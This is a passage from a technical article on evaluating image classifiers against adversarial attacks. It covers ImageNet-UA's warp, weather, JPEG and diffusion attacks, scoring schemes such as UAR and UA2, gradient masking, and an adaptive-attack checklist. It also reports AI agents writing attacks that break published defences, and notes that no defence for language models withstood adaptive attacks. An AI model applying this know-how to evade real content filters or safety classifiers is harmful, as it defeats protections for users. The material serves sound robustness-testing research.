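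Snow and compression also damage photographs without an attacker, and benchmarks such as ImageNet-C measure accuracy on random corruptions of this kind. Kaufmann and colleagues compared random hidden variables with optimised ones on 1,000 ImageNet images to see how much damage the search adds. The table gives the accuracy of two undefended networks, the older ResNet-50 and the more recent ConvNeXt-V2-tiny.

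| Attack | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, optimised | ConvNeXt, random | ConvNeXt, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | – | 82.1% | – |
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| Elastic | 62.8% | 22.2% | 75.2% | 23.2% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 30.8% | 74.4% | 22.3% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 10.0% | 69.7% | 7.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 4.3% | 60.7% | 3.5% |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 4.8% | 81.5% | 6.0% |
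| Snow | 74.8% | 3.1% | 81.4% | 0.6% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 30.4% | 72.8% | 34.2% |
| Mean of the eight | 56.4% | 13.2% | 74.7% | 12.2% |

Random JPEG, Pixel and Snow changes barely affect ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt, but optimised ones defeat both almost completely. Kaleidoscope is an exception on ResNet-50, where random polygons do nearly all the damage and optimising them lowers accuracy by only two more points. A low score in that case mainly shows that the network is not robust to polygons, even random ones. On ConvNeXt, most of the damage from Kaleidoscope comes from the optimisation.

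The optimised figures differ from the paper's main results, in which ResNet-50 averages 1.6%. Kaufmann and colleagues do not explain why, so the table is more useful for comparing random and optimised changes than for judging how strong the attacks can be.

Testing only with random distortions can also lead a developer to choose the model that is easier to attack. In a separate comparison, an undefended ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy on random versions of the core attacks, against 43.2% for one adversarially trained in an L2 ball. When the attacks were optimised, accuracy fell to 1.6% for the undefended network and 13.9% for the adversarially trained one.

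Trying more random settings helps little. With 1,000 random settings per image, average accuracy fell only to 74.1%, compared with 7.2% under the gradient search. There are thousands of hidden variables, so 1,000 attempts cover almost none of the possible settings.

An optimised distortion can also be harder to see than a random one. In examples from the 2019 version, the snowflakes became fainter during the search, yet the classifier made confident errors that heavier random snow did not cause.

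### Colours, warps and patches

The eleven other ImageNet-UA attacks include HSV, which runs PGD on the image's hue, saturation and brightness values. It can recolour one part of an image while leaving the same colour unchanged elsewhere. A photo filter usually changes every pixel of one colour in the same way, so a tester imitating one would choose hidden variables that define a single colour change for the whole image.

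*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) warps an image's colour channels with a displacement field like Elastic's. ImageNet-UA also includes other warps, such as Klotski, which slides separate blocks of the picture, and Whirlpool, which twists it around several points.

Patches are harder to optimise. Nan and colleagues write a patched image as

$$x'=x\,(1-m)+p\,m,$$

where p contains the patch's colours and the mask m is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. PGD can adjust p, but the position and size of the patch are whole numbers and have no gradient, so a tester has to search for them in some other way. The ImageNet-UA attack called Prison avoids the problem by placing grey bars across the image and optimising only the pixels inside them.

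Someone who prints a patch cannot adjust it for each photograph. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) therefore pastes a patch into each aerial image and then applies brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change, each with equal probability. The weather covers both the patch and the background, as it would outdoors. The attacker optimises the patch but not the weather, so the test combines an optimised attack with random corruption.

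#### Combining several changes

A tester can also combine attacks by using the output of one as the input to the next:

$$x'=A_2(A_1(x,\delta_1),\delta_2)$$

PGD can then search over δ₁ and δ₂ together. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) combines a warp with pixel noise in this way, and Nan and colleagues combine blur, patches and warps. If each attack has a setting that leaves the image unchanged, the combined perturbation set includes every perturbation that either attack can produce alone. The limits need to be rechecked for the combination, because a blur and a patch that are each harmless may together hide the object.

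The Mix attack in ImageNet-UA blends the image with one from another class, in proportions that vary smoothly across the picture.

### Simulated weather

The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA included Fog, which optimises the inputs to a standard computer-graphics algorithm for drawing fog. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to attack classifiers of satellite images. Its attack, FogFool, adds together six layers of smooth random noise, each with finer detail and half the strength of the one before. It then blends this fog with the photograph and uses gradients to adjust the fog.

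Tests of the fog attack covered eight convolutional networks and two datasets. At the chosen density, unoptimised fog left most of the networks with over 90% of their original accuracy. After 20 optimisation steps, the fog fooled the networks on an average of 96.79% of the images they had previously classified correctly in one dataset and 99.96% in the other.

Zhuang and colleagues set no Lp limit, but their settings imply one. Each step changes the fog by at most 1/255, and the adjustable fog supplies 48% of each pixel's final value. Ignoring the fixed smoothing after each step, the search can therefore change a pixel by at most 9.6/255 over 20 steps, which is close to the usual L∞ radius for CIFAR-10. Part of FogFool's success may come from ordinary small noise on top of the fog, even though the smoothing makes that noise less jagged.

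Weather simulators often contain steps with no gradient. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (January 2026) attacks models that process both images and text. It searches over raindrops and lighting with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that generates candidates and concentrates later ones around the best. Because CMA-ES doesn't need gradients, an attack can use a wider range of simulators.

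*ALLUDE* (2026) goes further towards realism by placing attacked objects in a photorealistic 3D scene. It optimises an object's surface texture with PGD and other gradient attacks, and offers nine conditions, including night, rain and fog at different strengths. The attacker controls only the object, which is closer to what someone could do with paint than an attack that also changes the background.

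### Images from generative models

A generative model can also serve as the function A. Early attacks changed the latent code from which the model produces an image. Kang and colleagues rejected these attacks in 2019 because one family was weak and worked only on simple images, while another was unstable.

Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), an early example called DiffAttack first runs this process backwards to find a noisy code that reproduces a given photograph. It then changes the code to fool a classifier, with extra terms in the loss to preserve the picture's structure. *ScoreAdv* (2025) instead steers individual denoising steps towards misclassification.

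*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes adversarial images ten times faster than existing diffusion attacks, using between 3 and 20 denoising steps where earlier methods typically needed hundreds. Images made using a VGG network also fooled other ImageNet classifiers, with success rates from 70.6% on a ResNet to 97.8% on ShuffleNet.

Diffusion models have largely solved the old problem of poor image quality, but their perturbation sets remain hard to define. A small change to the latent code may alter the texture of a dog's fur or turn the dog into another animal, and the tester cannot tell which from the size of the change. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an inherent conflict between keeping the image consistent and fooling the classifier. An optimiser can improve its attack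 score by making the image worse. Testers who use different diffusion models would also be running different tests.

Generative attacks are therefore better for discovering failures than for comparing classifiers at a fixed strength. A person can inspect a few hundred generated images and discard the bad ones, but a benchmark needs limits set before anyone sees the images.

### The hidden variables and their own Lp ball

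Mathematically, ImageNet-UA moves the ball from the pixels to the hidden variables, but the resulting images can be far outside any useful ball in pixel space. For example, if Elastic moves every pixel of the two-grey picture by one position, the result is almost ten times the usual L2 radius away from the original. Nan and colleagues point out that one can describe any altered image as the original plus noise, but that a ball large enough to include these changes may also include images of other classes.

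The objection is stronger for some attacks than for others. JPEG's cosine transform is linear, so apart from the rounding and reduced colour resolution, the attack searches a rotated and stretched box in pixel space. Its changes are still a kind of added noise, and they may resemble the training examples of an Lp-trained classifier more than warps or polygons do. In the main results of Kaufmann and colleagues, the L2-trained ResNet-50 was 39.7% accurate under JPEG but at most 19.4% accurate under any other core attack. The resemblance does not always help, since a ResNet-50 trained in the L∞ ball at 8/255 was only 6.9% accurate under JPEG.

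A bound on hidden variables also has the same weakness as the pixel ball, because changes of equal size need not be equally noticeable. A two-pixel displacement may be invisible in grass but obvious in a line of text. The recipe lets a tester choose more meaningful variables, but does not ensure that a single numerical bound on them is sensible.

### Whether real attackers use kaleidoscopes

Real evaders crop pictures, add borders and text, and recolour logos or use old versions of them. None of the eight core attacks crops an image or writes on it. Pixel and JPEG produce images that resemble poor copies, but evaders seem unlikely to cover a banned photograph with coloured polygons, as another of the attacks does.

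Kaufmann and colleagues do not present the core attacks as a survey of criminals' methods. Strange attacks have some value in testing unforeseen robustness, because developers are unlikely to have trained for them, and people can still recognise most of the attacked images. But a classifier's resistance to polygons is useful evidence about its security only if it correlates with resistance to the changes that attackers make, and Kaufmann and colleagues do not test whether it does.

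Including Kaleidoscope changes which model appears best. In the main results, which include it, DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, averages 27.7%, ahead of an L∞-trained vision transformer at 25.8%. Without Kaleidoscope, DINOv2 would average 25.1% and the L∞-trained model 28.3%.

A tester can use the same recipe for a particular system by choosing a more realistic function. To imitate the illegal streamer, the tester could let δ contain the positions of the crop's four edges and the colours of the border. Interpolation would supply the gradients, as it does in Elastic. The bound would be the tightest crop that viewers will still watch, which the tester can find by showing viewers different crops.

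## Setting attack strength and testing that the attacks work

Every attack in ImageNet-UA has a bound ε on its hidden variables, which the tester has to choose. Every classifier looks robust if ε is too small, and even people cannot recognise the images if it is too large. Even with a sensible ε, a classifier may score well only because the attack failed to find the images that fool it.

### Comparing the strengths of different attacks

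The attack strength ε measures something different in each attack, so comparing its values across attacks doesn't show which one is hardest to withstand. In L∞, ε is a change in pixel value. In Elastic it is a displacement, and in Fog it is a setting of the algorithm that draws the fog. The largest values in the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA were 32 for L∞ (on the 0–255 scale), 16 for Elastic and 8,192 for Fog.

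Kang and colleagues put the attacks on a common scale by measuring how well a defender who knows the attack in advance can do. The adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the highest accuracy that adversarial training on attack A achieves against A at strength ε. The training strength may differ from ε, because this sometimes gives higher accuracy. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, they always use a ResNet-50.

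| ATA at each test strength | L∞ | Elastic | JPEG | Gabor | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 84.6% (ε = 1) | 85.9% (ε = 0.25) | 85.0% (ε = 0.062) | 84.0% (ε = 6.25) | 85.8% (ε = 128) |
| Second | 82.1% (ε = 2) | 83.2% (ε = 0.5) | 83.2% (ε = 0.125) | 79.8% (ε = 12.5) | 83.8% (ε = 256) |
| Third | 76.2% (ε = 4) | 78.1% (ε = 2) | 79.3% (ε = 0.25) | 79.8% (ε = 25) | 79.0% (ε = 512) |
| Fourth | 66.9% (ε = 8) | 75.6% (ε = 4) | 72.8% (ε = 0.5) | 66.2% (ε = 400) | 68.4% (ε = 2,048) |
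| Fifth | 40.1% (ε = 16) | 57.0% (ε = 8) | 34.8% (ε = 1) | 44.7% (ε = 800) | 67.9% (ε = 4,096) |
| Highest | 12.9% (ε = 32) | 22.5% (ε = 16) | 1.1% (ε = 2) | 14.6% (ε = 1,600) | 64.7% (ε = 8,192) |
| Sum of the six | 362.8 | 402.3 | 356.2 | 369.1 | 449.6 |

Doubling ε can have a large or small effect on ATA. Raising ε from 1 to 2 for JPEG cuts ATA from 34.8% to 1.1%, while raising it from 4,096 to 8,192 for Fog cuts ATA only from 67.9% to 64.7%.

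Kang and colleagues chose the six strengths for each attack as follows:

1. Find the largest strength at which an adversarially trained network does about as well under attack as an ordinary network does on unaltered images. On ImageNet-100, this means within three points of 87%. This strength is the minimum.
2. Find the smallest strength that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. This strength is the maximum.
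3. Double the strength repeatedly from the minimum to the maximum, and compute the ATA each time.
4. Keep the six strengths whose ATAs are closest to those of the L∞ attack, measured by the sum of the absolute differences.

For Gabor, the minimum is 6.25 and the maximum is 3,200, which gives ten candidates and 210 ways to choose six. The ATAs of the chosen six differ from the L∞ values by a total of 13.5 points. For Fog, the total is 86.8 points, because the trained network still has 64.7% accuracy at the strongest setting. No Fog setting in the range lowered accuracy to the 25% limit, so the maximum must have been set because the images confused people. The calibration therefore makes the attacks only roughly equal in difficulty, and the score has to correct for the remaining differences.

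### UAR and mUAR

UAR, or Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, divides a classifier's accuracies under one attack by the ATAs:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(f,A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

A score near 100 means the classifier does about as well against the attack as a network trained on that attack. The benchmark's overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR across six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

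An undefended ResNet-50 has a UAR of 7.3 against the L∞ attack. The ATAs for that attack sum to 362.8, so the network's accuracies at the six attack strengths sum to 0.073 × 362.8 = 26.5. Its average accuracy is therefore 4.4%, compared with 60.5% for networks trained on the attack.

UAR divides the sum of a classifier's accuracies by the sum of the ATAs, so one very small ATA cannot dominate the score. At the highest JPEG strength, for example, the ATA is 1.1%, so a classifier with 3.3% accuracy has three times the reference accuracy. This result would add 50 points to the score if UAR averaged the six separate ratios, but it adds only 0.9 under the actual formula.

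The drawback is that low strengths count the most, because accuracies are higher there. A classifier that matched the ATA at L∞ strengths of 1, 2 and 4 but scored 0% at 8, 16 and 32 would have a UAR of 100 × 242.9/362.8, or about 67. The score also depends on how well adversarial training works for each attack. Where training works badly, the ATA is low and every classifier gets a higher UAR. Since the reference network is a ResNet-50, a better architecture could in principle score above 100.

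The calibration took a lot of compute, and the whole study involved 48 adversarially trained networks. But a developer can use the published ATAs to score a new defence by running each attack only six times.

Testing at a single strength can mislead. Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against L2 changes and then tested it on the Elastic attack. It seemed to resist the warping well at small displacements, but not at large ones. When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it warned that testing too narrow a range of strengths can reverse the conclusion about a defence. UAR covers the whole range but combines the results into one number, so a reader still needs the accuracy at each strength to see where a defence fails.

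### Fixed strengths in the 2023 version

Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the division by ATA in 2023. Their score, UA2, is a plain average of accuracies, with each attack at one fixed strength. It has low, medium and high-strength versions, and "UA2" without a label means the medium one. The table also reports a study in which people labelled attacked images, to check that the medium strength preserves what the image shows.

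| Attack | Low | Medium | High | People correct | People found too corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| JPEG | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Gabor | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 3 | 5 | 10 | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 91.4% | 1.8% |
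| Snow | 10 | 15 | 25 | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 80.2% | 16.0% |

Plain accuracy is easier to understand than UAR and doesn't require training a reference network for each new attack. But 20% accuracy under one attack counts the same as 20% under another, even if the best achievable accuracies are 80% and 25%. The ratio of the highest to the lowest strength for each attack also fell, from at least 32 in 2019 to at most six in 2023. A defence that fails only under very strong warping could pass all three levels.

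### What people saw in the attacked images

Four people rated each image, and the majority decided the label. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people labelled 91.2% of attacked images correctly, against 95.4% of unaltered ones. The eight figures in the table average 90.8%, but the difference is too small to matter. Glitch is the clear outlier. People could still recognise most of the attacked images, so the low scores of classifiers are not mainly due to destroyed content. The best ImageNet model averages only 27.7% on the same attacks.

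The study is weaker evidence that every image still matches its correct label. Raters chose from a list that they knew included the right label, which is easier than naming an object unaided. The instructions also discouraged them from marking images as too corrupted. They took four seconds per image on average. The paper gives the number of classes as 200 in one place and 100 in another.

A small rise in definite mistakes may matter more than the images people rejected. On unaltered images, correct answers and rejections add up to 99.6%, leaving 0.4% for wrong labels and split votes. On attacked images, this remainder averages 4.8%, and for Wood and Snow it is 6.8%. Some of these images may be hard to read, but in others the attack may have made the object look like something else.

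Kaufmann and colleagues do not name the model that the attacks targeted. This matters because, according to OpenAI's announcement, attacks with a large budget use all of it only against strong defences, and their images become visibly more distorted. If the images in the study came from attacks on an undefended network, people might do worse on images made to fool a robust one. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on their very robust CIFAR-10 model produced hundreds of images that people could not label correctly. A tester comparing strong defences should therefore repeat the human check with images made against the strongest of them.

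### When the search is too weak

Kaufmann and colleagues found that PGD greatly overstated the accuracy of DINOv2 ViT-large, the top model in their UA2 ranking, under L∞ attack. The model seemed to keep some accuracy against PGD even though it had no adversarial training. They discovered the overstatement by attacking the model with APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD with adaptive step sizes.

| Model and attack | L∞ 2/255 | L∞ 4/255 | L∞ 8/255 |
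|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, PGD | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2, APGD on cross-entropy | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| DINOv2, APGD on both losses | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, APGD on cross-entropy | 46.2% | 37.9% | 22.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, APGD on both losses | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% |

At 4/255, the stronger attacks removed all of DINOv2's remaining accuracy but only 5.1 points of the trained ResNet-50's. The PGD results had already given reason to doubt DINOv2's measured robustness, because making the radius four times larger lowered its accuracy by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.9 for the ResNet-50. A larger ball contains every image in the smaller one and many more, so a very small drop in accuracy suggests that something other than the radius is limiting the attack.

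A weak search for adversarial examples can also reverse the ranking of two models. On ImageNet-100 at 8/255, DINOv2 scored 37.7% under PGD and the ResNet-50 scored 15.7%. Under the stronger attacks, DINOv2 fell to 0.0% and the ResNet-50 to 13.6%.

Other work confirms that DINOv2 is vulnerable to small adversarial changes. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that it withstands blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, but that ordinary PGD ruins its performance. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) used PGD to change DINOv2's internal features instead of its final answer and found the model extremely vulnerable. PGD can therefore break DINOv2 with a suitable objective and settings.

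#### What this means for UA2

UA2 also relies on PGD, which takes steps of fixed size through the hidden variables. Kaufmann and colleagues tuned the step size for each attack, but they ran the stronger search on DINOv2 only in the L∞ ball. DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7% is therefore an upper bound that may be much too high. The L∞-trained vision transformer ranked below it has 25.8%, so a stronger search would change the order if it lowered DINOv2's score by two points more than the transformer's.

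Some undefended models don't have this problem. PGD reduced the accuracy of the undefended ConvNeXt-V2, Swin and ResNet-50 models to 0.0% at 4/255, so a stronger attack could not have lowered it further. But a search that works on pixels may still get stuck on the hidden variables of Gabor or Wood. The unexplained gap between the undefended ResNet-50's two averages, 1.6% and 13.2%, is another reason to treat such scores with caution.

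Repeating the attacks from other random starting points is not enough to show that they work, because a search that stalls for a systematic reason will stall every time. UA2 is repeatable, with a standard deviation across five repetitions of 0.1 points for an undefended ResNet-50 and 0.04 for an L2-trained one. A better check would be to run APGD on the hidden variables, which is straightforward because APGD needs only a gradient and a projection. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest AutoAttack as a comparison for future work.

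### Gradient masking

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three kinds of gradient that can make PGD stall even when adversarial examples exist nearby:

- Gradients that are missing or wrong, because of a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- Gradients that change from one run to the next, because the classifier contains random components.
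- Gradients that are too small or too large for the attack to use.

Masking can occur without a deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in ordinary networks trained on images from paper ballots. These networks often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. If the correct class's raw score is 110 higher than the other's, the other class has a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then 0, and PGD does not change the image. A loss based on the difference between the raw scores still has a useful gradient, and the study solved the problem with a modified form of AutoAttack's ratio loss.

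APGD with the same cross-entropy loss reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.8%, so zero gradients cannot be the main reason PGD failed on it. Most of the difference between the two attacks' results must come from how they search the Lp ball.

Inspecting a network's design is not enough to rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable models with no component, such as JPEG compression, that would break the gradients.

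### How an adaptive attack proceeds

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The defence makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and obtains predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax, meant to stop any one layer or class from dominating, then combines the predictions. The defence seemed promising because it resisted AutoAttack and because changes optimised to fool it looked like the target class.

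The researchers attacked the defence at an L∞ radius of 8/255, adding one improvement at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, aimed at a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
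| Same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Each row averages ten runs on the same 100 test images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance. Attacking the simpler copy helped the most on CIFAR-10. The images that fooled the copy also fooled the real defence, which shows that CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. None of the techniques was new, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known methods thoroughly.

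Their own first attack had an error. It ran in several stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than the rules allowed. The designer of the defence found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected attack.

### A checklist for adaptive testing

The following checks cover the most common failures. They apply to attacks on hidden variables as well as to Lp attacks, with a few adjustments.

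1. Plot accuracy against attack strength. It should fall as the strength rises. For one network in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the results of APGD did not change steadily in one direction, which is a sign of masking. With an unlimited budget, a pixel attack should reach an accuracy near zero, because it can turn any image into any other. This last test does not carry over to every attack, since Pixel at full strength only makes an image blocky.
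2. Compare attacks whose order is predictable. Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one, and attacks with gradients should beat those without. If random search does better than PGD, the gradients are probably unreliable.
3. Check the gradient itself. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence, moves each image slightly forwards and backwards in random directions and compares the measured slope of the loss with the slope that the gradient predicts. The two agreed closely. This test can catch a wrong gradient, but a correct local slope may still lead nowhere useful.
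4. Work around whatever blocks the search. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many runs. If a component has no useful gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation while computing the gradient, as the JPEG attack does with rounding. Then test the resulting images on the complete defence.
5. Add steps, starting points and loss functions until accuracy stops falling, and count an image as broken if any attempt succeeds. Kang and colleagues compared 50 steps with 200 for their 2019 attacks and found only minor differences. That suggests they had used enough steps, though extra steps would not have revealed a masked gradient.
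6. Test the attack on a classifier that it ought to break. Zhang and colleagues used a method that retrains the final layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The defence's original evaluation code found one only 60% of the time.
7. Check the software. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss.
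8. Save the attacked images and check them with a separate program that uses the original defence and data. Zhang and colleagues adopted this practice after their error. For an attack such as Elastic, the program should also check the bound on the saved hidden variables and use them to recreate the image, because the pixels alone do not show whether the attack stayed within its limits.

Standard software such as AutoAttack helps with parts of this, and *Auto-ART* (2026) offers more than 50 attacks and a test for gradient masking. Step 4 is still necessary with either tool, because it depends on how the particular defence works.

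### Which defences survive

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites three well-known studies in which researchers broke ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and thirteen more defences published between 2018 and 2020. According to the paper, adversarial training has held up, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and its protection does not extend to other threat models.

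Some newer defences may also withstand adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Under adaptive attacks, one defence lost its apparent robustness, but another, which reconstructs images with realistic detail, lost only a little. The attack that used this second defence's true gradients was the most effective or nearly so, which is evidence against gradient masking. At a radius of 16/255, however, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, so masking may explain some of the defence's robustness at high attack strengths.

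The same pattern appears outside image classification. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that none of twelve defences for language models withstood strong adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers had overestimated defences against reconstructing a model's training data because they tested with fixed attacks.

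### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive testing takes expert time, and few developers have an incentive to break their own work. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack could make such tests routine. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents do this on image defences. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, up from 21% for the best single agent in the preprint a few months earlier.

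The preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) shows where that earlier agent failed. It got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and found working one-step attacks on 13 and working multi-step attacks on 11. Old software was a large obstacle, since no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of the TensorFlow library. Many of the failures therefore reflect the difficulty of running research code, so a defence that an agent failed to break may still be weak.

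A successful attack also needs careful interpretation. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if the attack leaves it with less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.0% under AutoAttack, would narrowly avoid being counted as broken, although its robustness is real. The researchers also say they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original method fails.

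These success rates date from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since developed attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining known ideas. The image benchmark covers only L∞ attacks, so it does not measure how well agents would adapt a warp or a colour change to a new defence. Trying an agent is cheap, since the runs in the preprint cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

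## Turning accuracy under many attacks into one score

Testing a classifier on several attacks produces a list of accuracies, and comparing classifiers usually means reducing that list to one number. Kaufmann and colleagues do this with UA2, or Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy. It is the expected accuracy over a distribution of attackers, with an equal weight on each of the eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(f,A,\varepsilon_A)$$

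Acc(f, A, ε_A) is the accuracy of classifier f under attack A at its fixed strength ε_A.

### How the weights decide the ranking

DINOv2 ViT-large and the L∞-trained vision transformer ranked below it, ViT-base, have similar UA2 scores but very different accuracies under the separate attacks.

| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large | L∞-trained ViT-base | DINOv2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3% | 52.6% | −38.3 |
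| Elastic | 42.6% | 26.3% | 16.3 |
| Wood | 39.7% | 47.2% | −7.5 |
| Glitch | 17.7% | 13.8% | 3.9 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2% | 8.1% | 38.1 |
| Pixel | 17.2% | 11.9% | 5.3 |
| Snow | 14.2% | 27.1% | −12.9 |
| Gabor | 29.9% | 19.5% | 10.4 |
| UA2 | 27.7% | 25.8% | 1.9 |

Suppose JPEG has weight w and the other seven attacks share the rest equally. Those seven average 29.64% for DINOv2 and 21.99% for ViT-base, so the two models have the same score when

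$$14.3w+29.64(1-w)=52.6w+21.99(1-w).$$

The two models tie at 27.1% when the JPEG weight w is 0.167, and ViT-base leads at any higher weight. If JPEG-style attackers made up a fifth of the population, ViT-base would lead 28.1% to 26.6%. Reducing Kaleidoscope's weight from 12.5% to below 7.9% would also reverse the ranking.

Few testers could say whether JPEG-style attackers make up an eighth or a sixth of the total, so a 1.9-point difference in UA2 is a poor reason to choose DINOv2. The accuracies on individual attacks are more useful because they give a tester a clear reason to prefer one model if they expect polygons and warps, or the other if they expect compression-like noise.

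The lowest accuracy in each column is an upper limit on union accuracy. That limit is 14.2% for DINOv2 (under Snow) and 8.1% for ViT-base (under Kaleidoscope). The true figures could be much lower, but the published accuracies aren't enough to calculate them. The DINOv2 figures also come from PGD, which badly overstated that model's accuracy in the L∞ ball, so its limit may be too high.

A mean can hide complete failure against a single attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, an undefended network, has a UA2 (mean accuracy over the eight attacks) of 19.2%, but its accuracy under the JPEG attack is 0.0%. An attacker who could choose among the eight would defeat it on essentially every image.

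### The competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues object that a plain average of accuracies depends on how hard the attacks are. Their competitiveness ratio (CR) therefore divides each accuracy by a reference accuracy, acc*, from networks trained on that very attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_P\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

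Each P is one type of attack at one strength, and n is the number of such settings. Unlike the 2019 UAR score, the average CR divides by the reference accuracy in each setting before adding up the results across strengths, so a setting with a very low reference accuracy can have a large effect on the average.

Dividing can change which defence looks better. Take two attacks with reference accuracies of 80% and 20%.

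| Defence | Accuracy, easier attack | Accuracy, harder attack | Mean accuracy | Average CR | Worst CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 50 | 25 |
| Y | 40% | 15% | 27.5% | 62.5 | 50 |

Defence X would classify more attacked images correctly if both attacks were equally common, but Defence Y comes closer to the achievable accuracy. Someone deploying a filter needs the first comparison, because an unavoidable error does as much harm as an avoidable one. The second is often fairer for a researcher comparing training methods.

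Each reference value is the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained on the attack, so a better network could score above 100, as it can with UAR.

### The MultiRobustBench results

MultiRobustBench, the leaderboard that Dai and colleagues built around this ratio, covers 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. It tests them on nine types of attack:

- noise in the L1, L2 and L∞ balls;
- StAdv, the original warping attack of Xiao and colleagues, and Elastic, its smoothed descendant;
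- two versions of the JPEG attack, with L1 and L∞ bounds;
- ReColor, which shifts colours and penalises uneven changes between neighbouring pixels;
- attacks bounded by LPIPS, the learned measure of image similarity.

Each attack type has 20 strengths, and unaltered images count as one more setting, which makes 181 equally weighted settings. The leaderboard ranks the models once by average CR and once by worst CR. The table combines the top three of each ranking.

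| Defence | Unaltered images | Average CR | Worst CR | Settings covered in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
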